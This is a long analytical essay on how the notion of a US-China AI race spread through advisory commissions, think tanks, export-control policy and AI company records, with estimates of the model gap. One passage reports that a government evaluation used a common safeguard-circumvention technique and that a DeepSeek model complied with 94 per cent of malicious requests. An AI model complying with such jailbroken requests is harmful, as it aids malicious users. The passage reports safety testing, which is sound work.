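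When the commission published its interim report in November 2019, Schmidt promised that "the final report will say how we will win this competition" (TechNode, 2019). The commissioners were already recommending wider export controls. They were therefore assuming that there was a competition to win 16 months before they finished their work.

In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI called China an "AI peer" and wrote that its "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". The commissioners had thus at least considered both China's intentions, shown by its plans, and its capability, shown by its resources and progress. They asked for $40 billion for AI research, which they called a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat. They wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in making chips, according to ETCentric's *National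 Security Commission on AI Pinpoints Chinese Threat*. They thought controls on advanced hardware, particularly the machines that make chips, would do more for security than controls on any other part of AI, according to *AI Technology Is in the Crosshairs of National Security Restrictions*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

The commissioners were more careful than many people who later quoted them. They wrote that the race for AI supremacy was "not like the space race to the moon". They also thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or "severing all technology commerce", as Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

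The government adopted some of this advice. The Pentagon's AI budget request slightly more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, although the commission had wanted a fivefold increase in AI spending. The government eventually went further on chips than the commissioners had proposed.

### How the advice became chip controls

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University. Its first director, Jason Matheny, also sat on the NSCAI. Three of its scholars, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, co-authored reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control over the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By 2021 all four were working for President Biden, as was Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission.

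The Wire China (2025) interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about what happened next. Work on the equipment controls began as early as the presidential transition. Chhabra became a key architect of them and won cooperation from several departments. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the magazine that CSET and the commission were the most influential institutions outside government on the subject. Such interviews are better evidence of influence than a list of job titles, though many of the officials were anonymous and some were describing their own achievements.

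RAND's part in the 2022 controls is harder to establish. Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022, three months before the government announced the controls, but Transformer does not name a RAND study that led to them. It does report that a strategy Anthropic's chief executive promoted in 2024 came from a RAND draft. Under that strategy, allied countries would advance quickly while denying chips to their rivals.

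Open Philanthropy, the foundation that helped pay for CSET and RAND, also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its founder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which favours strict chip controls. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo presents these connections as an important source of the policy. They show how a small group of people with similar concerns came to work together, but not that the foundation told anyone what to conclude. People worried about catastrophic risks from AI might well have supported the controls without its money.

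On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". Schmidt's commission had asked for a lead of two generations, so Sullivan was calling its goal insufficient. According to a White House link on Longterm Wiki, he was speaking at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt had set up after the commission closed.

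Three weeks later, on 7 October, the administration announced its controls on sales to China of high-performance AI chips and the equipment to make them. Officials would refuse licences by default. The controls also used the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington block goods made anywhere in the world with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory could not simply take over an order that an American one had to refuse.

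CSET's influence is easier to believe than the Gaither committee's because people who wrote its policy papers went on to draft the rules themselves. But Biden's team chose these people, perhaps because it already agreed with them, and other factors also favored new rules. The first Trump administration had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and extended the foreign direct product rule in 2020. McGuire said this had shown the commission's staff that the necessary legal tools existed. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan, which a former official said created an "enabling environment". This fits Halperin's view that advisers have to wait for a crisis and a willing president before their plans are adopted.

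Biden seems to have been willing to compete aggressively with China. Four people told The Wire China that his instruction on economic and technological competition was to "go for the jugular", though he wanted the chip controls kept narrow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a January 2025 Axios article, which said of his senior officials that "every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us". That was the journalists' summary of private conversations, and the officials may have been describing their record in the terms they expected to last.

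### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls could point to research from CSET, which found that China's military depended on American technology, and on advanced factories in Taiwan and South Korea, for its AI chips. They argued that the controls did not have to be perfect, and would work if they raised China's costs and delayed its best models while the United States moved ahead. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours the controls, said the Chinese government had been investing heavily in chips since 2014, long before the controls, in reply to the common objection that they would drive China to build its own chip industry. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, judged two months after the announcement that the government had got the scope, scale and timing right, despite some flaws.

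Dependence on American designs is the best documented part of this case. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described a shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint. If Huawei makes about 2 per cent as much computing capacity as the United States, export controls can certainly hurt Chinese developers. The estimate is consistent with Feith's argument for preserving an American lead, but it doesn't support politicians' warnings that China is about to overtake the United States.

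The military argument also has a gap. Triolo says the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no military ties. This is compatible with CSET's finding, since an army may use American technology even if DeepSeek does no work for it. To justify a ban on the whole country, supporters therefore need to show that chips sold to civilians would reach the military, or that civilian AI is itself a danger. The first claim has some support, as The Wire China describes growing evidence of smuggling and military purchases, though Nvidia disputes that evidence. The second depends on how much advantage a country would gain from leading in AI.

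Triolo also lists harms that he thinks the advisers ignored: lost sales across the chip industry, Chinese restrictions on critical minerals, and a greater danger over Taiwan. He argues that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were about to reach AGI on chips made in Taiwan, they might take action against the island that they would not otherwise have considered. This prediction about Chinese leaders' intentions needs as much evidence as the claims he criticises.

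### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 as a permanent body to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. In its 2024 report, the commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). This went further than the NSCAI, which had asked for research money and export controls.

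The case for a sprint requires evidence that the rival is pursuing the same goal or soon will be. China's ambition in AI was easy to document, but its government had announced no crash programme for AGI. The original Manhattan Project was also an awkward precedent, because it had raced against a German crash programme that never existed.

Advisory bodies also learn from one another. CSET's Emily Weinstein had testified before the same commission in 2022 and proposed a new system of export controls. This is a sensible way to gather expertise, but when a think tank and two commissions agree, a reader may be counting the same experts more than once. RAND's analysts had a similar problem in the 1950s because they all used the same secret estimates.

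One member of the commission, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI systems to the military. He later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration. Even so, the government did not adopt the proposal as the commission had suggested it. The White House's own strategy, published eight months after the proposal, left private companies to build advanced AI.

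### Winning by exporting

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, later said that R1 proved Trump right to rescind the order, but the model cannot have been the reason for the decision. Senator Chuck Schumer, the leader of the opposition Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder recount.

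The AI Action Plan followed in July, with "Winning the Race" on its cover. It said that America must win "just like we won the space race", the comparison that Schmidt's commission had rejected. It predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Arbel and Tokson dispute the economic prediction. They say that AI products show few network effects (a model does not become much more useful to each customer because others use it) and that customers can switch fairly easily.

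Companies had contributed ideas for the White House plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments and invoked China in every proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. It also aimed to spread American AI technology abroad.

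Under Biden, the goal had been to keep China from reaching AGI first. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction". If nobody is about to cross a finish line, winning can mean selling the most technology. Chip policy changed accordingly, though not all at once:

| Date | Decision on chips |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
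| October 2023 | Ban on the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first rules |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and equipment |
| January 2025 | "Diffusion" rule to control AI chip sales worldwide |
| April 2025 | Ban on Nvidia's H20, another chip designed for China |
| May 2025 | Announcement that the government would rescind the diffusion rule |
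| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips, replacing a presumption of denial |

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when companies should release their models, reports that US policy in July 2026 still aimed both to spread American AI and to keep important supplies from the country's competitors. Congress was also moving towards stricter rules. In April, a House committee advanced several export control bills, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

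Some officials told The Wire China that the H20 decision did not reflect a new strategy. Trump was negotiating over trade, the National Security Council had lost much of its expertise, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, could make his case directly to the president. Licence approvals had almost stopped, which kept some chips from Chinese buyers even as the White House talked of selling more. On this account, officials used the race to explain decisions they had made for other reasons.

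People who agreed that America must win continued to give opposite advice. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the National Security Council under both presidents, said the H20 sales gave China what it needed to overcome its "biggest constraint in the AI race". ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepted a ban on sales to the Chinese military but called losing the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* blamed poorly communicated controls for driving other countries away from American technology. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, called for winning "the race for global adoption".

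Tobin and Sacks disagree about whether Chinese companies that buy American chips will remain dependent on them or use them to train better models while Huawei catches up. Saying that the country is in a race does not help to answer this question, though evidence could.

Money was at stake on both sides of the argument. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but its revenue elsewhere grew faster, so China's share of its sales fell from 21 to 13 per cent. Sacks had invested in several AI companies, Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had worked at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Together they gave about 2.5 per cent of the $239 million the fund raised, so the gifts are weaker evidence of influence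 than the appointments.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was "an open secret in DC" that invoking China could get almost any policy through. The fights over AI regulation are a rough test of that claim.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website carrying the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so the veto is not evidence that the warning about China influenced him.

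The next year, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", and supporters ran advertisements making the same argument. Senator Ted Cruz had already argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than to regulate developers as Europe does. Democrats used similar language at a hearing in May 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Senator Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Yet in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators could believe in the race and still object to taking away states' power to regulate AI.

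The argument had more success inside the executive branch, where the president could act without a vote in Congress. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to integrate AI into a range of systems. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems do not do what people intend. The statement included no estimate of either risk.

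Companies also put money into elections. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two political funds and pays for the American Edge Project, whose advertisements warn about an AI race with China.

By mid-2026 the Trump administration was restricting American AI companies. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that an export restriction forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks, after which the government gave it limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. Critics argued that such measures could help China in the race. In September, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation.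 He replied that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He acknowledged that some guardrails might be possible but gave no details. Despite the talk of a race, President Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two leaders were due to continue their discussion of AI in Shenzhen in November.

Some evidence suggests that the language also had an effect in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. One remark cannot show that Chinese policy changed, but it describes how a security dilemma could begin.

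### Advisers who saw less of a threat

Not all think tanks raised the alarm. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan concluded that if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI, the United States would have "the decisive advantage". He did not tell Congress to relax, because he thinks Chinese developers are also competing on efficiency and on putting AI to use. His colleague Hass (2026) argues in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* that the word "race" oversimplifies both countries' aims. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society accepts that the competition and its risks are real but warns against building a strategy on the belief that the first country to reach AGI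 will win permanently.

Some of this work came from the institutions that critics hold responsible for the race, so a foundation's grant or a think tank's name is a poor guide to what researchers will conclude. In July 2024 CSET researchers co-wrote *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* for *Foreign Affairs*. In 2025 RAND published a collection of essays on the AI race in which the political scientist James Fearon questioned whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his argument, countries could protect their submarines and missiles with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argued that developing AGI faster could make the strategic balance more stable.

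Chan made his case in open testimony, with figures that anyone could check against company accounts. During the missile gap, by contrast, the Army's and Navy's low estimates stayed in secret footnotes. But Chan's testimony did not necessarily influence the committee. In the month he testified, both supporters and opponents of stricter chip controls could use his evidence, because it showed that China was short of compute and that American restrictions were one of the reasons.

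## What records from inside AI companies show

Reports and testimony to Congress show what advisers told the government about China, but not where the idea of an AI race began. Private messages between OpenAI's founders, many of them released in a lawsuit, go back to 2015, two years before Washington began to worry about Chinese AI. They show that some developers already believed they were in a race and feared Google as their rival. Ideas from think tanks also reached company leaders, but the clearest example dates from 2024, when the companies had already been giving the government their own warnings about China for years.

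### The first rival was Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit, and they announced OpenAI that December. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this message and many later ones:

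| Date | Writer | Rival | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Google | Someone else should build AI first |
| Feb. 2016 | Musk | DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London | It is causing him "extreme mental stress" |
| 12 July 2017 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research head | Google, Facebook | OpenAI needs far more chips to compete |
| 21 July 2017 | Musk | China | "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" |
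| Sept. 2017 | Sutskever and Greg Brockman | DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis | He might create an "AGI dictatorship", and so might Musk |
| Jan. 2018 | Musk | Google | OpenAI is "on a path of certain failure" |

These messages are the most direct evidence available, because the founders wrote them to each other at the time. But each side in the lawsuit had reason to choose messages that helped its case, and OpenAI blacked out some passages.

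China appears as a rival in only one of the published exchanges. Musk forwarded a newspaper article about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and called it "maybe another reason to change course". He seems to have feared that China would steal OpenAI's work, which is different from believing that China was ahead. Brockman agreed and replied with a path for OpenAI: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and at some unknown date a "government project".

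OpenAI's founders were considering a for-profit structure before Musk forwarded the article, which suggests that fear of China was not what turned OpenAI into a business. OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange during its dispute with Musk, also released a message from eight days earlier in which Brockman reported that Musk doubted a non-profit was still the right structure. The day before Musk forwarded the article, Sutskever listed "designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks. The founders had decided that they needed much more money for computing, and they compared themselves with Google. Sutskever estimated that one of Google's AI groups had about 100,000 of the chips used to train models, while OpenAI had 600.

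The founders knew more about Google's capability than about its intentions. Musk wrote that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but the published emails contain little evidence for this. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), Hassabis was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. One reader of the email archive asked why the founders feared Hassabis in particular. Others could suggest only that Google had bought DeepMind and that he was a champion at Diplomacy, a board game in which players betray their allies.

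Musk gave a similar account under oath in April 2026. He testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He was recalling events from a decade earlier to support his own case, which the court later dismissed (KTVU, *Live updates*). His testimony on this point is believable mainly because the emails from 2015 and 2016 match it.

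Outside ideas reached the founders, though apparently not from Washington. In January 2016 someone sent Musk a blog post arguing that publishing AI research openly could help an unscrupulous group build a dangerous system. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues, and within an hour Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be "less open" as they got closer to building AI. Another reader of the archive notes that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and had met him in 2015. Having read the same book is much weaker evidence of influence than a forwarded article with a reply.

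### What Altman told intelligence officials

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in The New Yorker, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" The blogger thezvi reproduces its passage on China in *OpenAI #16*. According to that passage, Altman told American intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. When the officials asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings, and after one of them he promised to send evidence but never did.

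Intelligence officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. One concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman told The New Yorker that he did not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way.

This evidence is less direct than the emails because it consists of officials' memories, nine years later, of conversations for which nobody has published notes. In his reply, Altman disputes the wording but does not deny the meetings. Brockman's email from the same summer gives the story some independent support because it shows that OpenAI's leaders had a government project in mind, though it does not show what Altman told anyone.

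Some retellings go further than the evidence. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, writes that the official concluded Altman "had made it all up". But the official's quoted words are about Altman using the claim as a sales pitch, which he could have done while believing it. Altman may also have been exaggerating something real, since China published its AI plan that July. But newspapers had covered the plan, so he could have named it when the officials asked. The plan was also to use AI in farming, manufacturing and surveillance, which is very different from a crash programme to build AGI.

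The episode resembles one from 1958, when Thomas Lanphier, who worked for a missile manufacturer, told the head of the CIA that the agency was missing Soviet missile tests. Both men worked for companies that would gain if the government believed them, and both times officials checked and found no evidence for the claim. The 2017 check seems to have been enough to keep the government from acting, since there is no sign that it gave OpenAI billions. The company later raised that money from private investors, mainly Microsoft.

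Altman warned officials about China a year before Congress created its commission on AI and four years before that commission reported. In this case, at least, a developer brought the claim of a race to the government.

### The countries plan

OpenAI also had an adviser who argued against racing. In 2017 Dario Amodei, then a researcher there, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. One idea was a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. By Hedley's account, Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

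The New Yorker reported that Brockman countered with a proposal that OpenAI set the great powers, including China and Russia, against each other and perhaps get them to bid for its technology. Employees came to call this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which "all of the nations need to give us funding", so that refusing would be "kind of dangerous".

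Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries can each pay OpenAI $1 billion. If only one pays, it gains an advantage worth $3 billion and the other loses $3 billion. If both pay, the advantages cancel out. Each country does better by paying, whatever the other does. If its rival refuses, paying makes it $2 billion. If its rival pays, paying too costs it $1 billion, but refusing costs it $3 billion. So even if neither country wanted a race beforehand, both pay, OpenAI collects $2 billion, and each country ends up $1 billion worse off than if neither had paid.

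OpenAI called this description of the discussions "ridiculous". It said that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about ways to encourage cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. Brockman has said he was not serious. According to The New Yorker, executives grew more excited about the plan and raised it with at least one potential donor, then dropped it later that month after several employees talked about quitting.

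The evidence for the countries plan is stronger than the evidence for Altman's meetings. Hedley and Clark spoke under their own names, and the magazine reviewed documents from the time. Clark now works for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but a junior researcher also remembered thinking at a company meeting that the plan was "completely fucking insane". Both sides agree that people at OpenAI discussed how to deal with several governments at once, but they disagree about the purpose and how seriously anyone took it. Publishing the documents might settle this.

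Even by the critics' account, OpenAI's staff stopped the plan before the company carried it out. Hedley thought Altman cared more about the risk of losing employees than about the risk of a war between great powers. If so, the employees had influence that an adviser with a slide presentation did not.

### An idea from RAND and an essay from a former employee

The "entente" strategy is the clearest case of an outside idea influencing a company leader. Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and became chief executive of Anthropic, described it in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" and credited it to a RAND draft, as Transformer reports. *The Hopium Wars*, a reply by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes his description of the strategy at length. A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and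 keeping chips from its adversaries.

The coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. It would also offer a carrot, a share in the benefits of AI, to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to "give up competing with democracies". Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Cold War ended and democracy seemed to have won.

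Amodei's acknowledgement is good evidence that the strategy came from RAND. It does not show that RAND persuaded him to worry about China, since he may have adopted the draft because he already agreed with it. Part of the strategy, restricting chip sales to China, had already been Biden administration policy for two years. Advisers had helped design those controls, a think tank included them in a wider strategy, and the head of an AI company then recommended that strategy to the public. A reader might have mistaken their agreement for three independent opinions.

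Tegmark's main objection is that the entente would lead to a "suicide race". In an arms race, he argues, the winner ends up better off than the loser, but if developers build AGI before they know how to control it, both sides lose, whoever finishes first. He thinks scaling quickly makes this likely, because powerful AI is proving easier to build than to control. He wants each country to set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and to allow AGI only when developers can show they can control it.

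As a commenter on the essay pointed out, the main disagreement is over whether losing control of AI is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule more might accept a fast race as the lesser danger. Tegmark, too, makes an untested claim about intentions when he writes that an American entente "virtually guarantees" China will respond in kind. His comparison with drugs and aircraft is also difficult to apply, because a country benefits from safe aircraft even if its neighbours' planes are dangerous, but a government that believes the first AGI will bring lasting dominance has a strong reason not to wait while others continue.

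Views within RAND differed on this. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to turn a polarised argument into practical proposals. They thought the world would need, among other things, a security system that kept competing powers reasonably stable.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought ideas from inside an AI company to the public. His "Situational Awareness" called for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy infrastructure and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake". His investment fund then gave him a financial interest in that construction.

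Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. This is a more careful claim than the one Altman reportedly made in 2017, that a Chinese Manhattan Project already existed, because it implies that China had not yet begun to race. It is also harder to check, because intelligence officials cannot look for a project that has yet to start. An American sprint in response to the prediction might itself prompt China to start racing.

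### Companies as advisers

In its 2025 comments on the White House's AI plan, OpenAI argued that the right policies would help democratic, American-led AI "prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". It cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster and increase the government's use of AI. A company that sells AI would want both even if China had no AI industry, so the comments are weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders feared, though they show which argument OpenAI expected to work on the Trump administration. OpenAI had used similar language a few months earlier in its published reply to Musk's lawsuit, a dispute between two American businesses, where it wrote that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI".

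Anthropic made a fuller argument in its 2026 paper, which describes two versions of 2028. In one, the US government has tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. Democracies have time to set rules for AI, and the United States has more leverage to persuade China to cooperate on safety. In the other, the US government has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by using them more widely in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap AI abroad.

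The paper draws partly on the entente, again combining a lead in AI, chip restrictions and a coalition that becomes more attractive as it gets stronger. But Anthropic does not cite RAND in this part of the argument, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than Amodei's acknowledgement in 2024.

Because the paper has only two scenarios, the policies that Anthropic favours lead to the good outcome by construction. The paper has no scenario in which the government tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, in which China responds to tighter controls by starting a sprint, or in which the two governments agree on limits while their models are about equally good. Anthropic calls the scenarios hypothetical. They illustrate the argument for tighter controls and make Anthropic's assumptions easy to see, but they cannot test that argument.

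Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what it recommends. It wants to stop distillation, in which Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect the answers of American models and use them to train their own. This takes customers from Anthropic and others. Distillation may still be a security problem. OpenAI and Google have condemned it too, but they have the same commercial interest.

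Some of the paper's evidence concerns safety. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models whoever is ahead, but they do not show that Chinese companies would take more care if they were two years behind.

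### Which rivalry changed what companies did?

Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate. This is frank, because Anthropic is describing pressure on itself. But the same reasoning applies to competition between American companies. In Anthropic's good scenario, the few companies that lead the world are all American. They might be two years ahead of China but only weeks apart, and a longer lead over China would not relieve the pressure from competing with one another.

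OpenAI's early records show how quickly a domestic rival could change a company's behaviour. On the day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make huge counter-offers to everyone OpenAI had recruited. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. According to Brockman's later account, the company raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch. No published record shows that the news from China in July 2017 had such an immediate effect.

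In a 2018 draft of its charter, OpenAI expressed concern that AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Two months earlier, Brockman had written to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". OpenAI promised in the draft that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The draft did not mention nationality, so the promise could have applied to Google.

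OpenAI's promise to stop competing was unusual, but it left the company much discretion. OpenAI could keep competing if it decided that a rival did not share its values, that the rival's chances were below even, or that OpenAI itself was closer to AGI. In June 2025 Altman wrote of superintelligence that "the takeoff has started". The New Yorker suggested that this was arguably when the charter called on OpenAI to stop competing. That reading is too strict, because the draft required another project to be ahead, and Altman had not written that one was.

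A business deal seems to have weakened the promise before anyone could test it. While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with the promise to assist a rival at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He later said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". According to The New Yorker, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei now runs a rival company, so the contract would be better evidence than his recollection. If he is right, OpenAI gave up some of its freedom to leave the race in exchange for the money to keep competing.

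In 2023, OpenAI also promised 20 per cent of the computing capacity it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Four people who worked on or with the team told The New Yorker that it got 1 to 2 per cent. The researchers believed that the company was keeping its best chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". None of the people thezvi quotes on the subject mentioned China.

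## Measuring the gap between US and Chinese AI

In late 2026, estimates of how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones ranged from about three to nine months. Estimates of the American advantage in chips and computing capacity ranged from threefold to twenty-five-fold. Most of these figures can be right, because some describe the best models, others the chips a country owns, and others the chips it makes in a year. To combine them, somebody would have to decide how many months' lead in model quality equals an advantage of a million chips, and the answer depends on how the AI will be used. A spy agency that breaks into computers wants the best model, while a government that wants AI in every factory may do better with a slightly worse model and enough chips to run it everywhere.

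### Months behind on tests

Comparisons of AI models usually measure the gap in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary ones, which customers can use only through the maker. He took the best open-weight score on an index of many tests and found the first day a public proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the open-weight leader was a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

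This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. When Kimi's makers published the model on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. People can therefore make the gap look smaller by quoting the lag on the day of a Chinese release, or larger by waiting a month.

Raschka's figure compares open-weight models with proprietary ones. It measures China's lag only because the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best proprietary ones are American. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects Chinese companies to stop giving away their most powerful models. If they do, the open-weight lag will seem to grow even if Chinese AI is improving as fast as before.

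Other groups have made similar estimates with different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, lists its findings in *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

| What the tests measure | Source | Date | Lag |
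|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | 7 months |

These estimates differ even on whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI's figure for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

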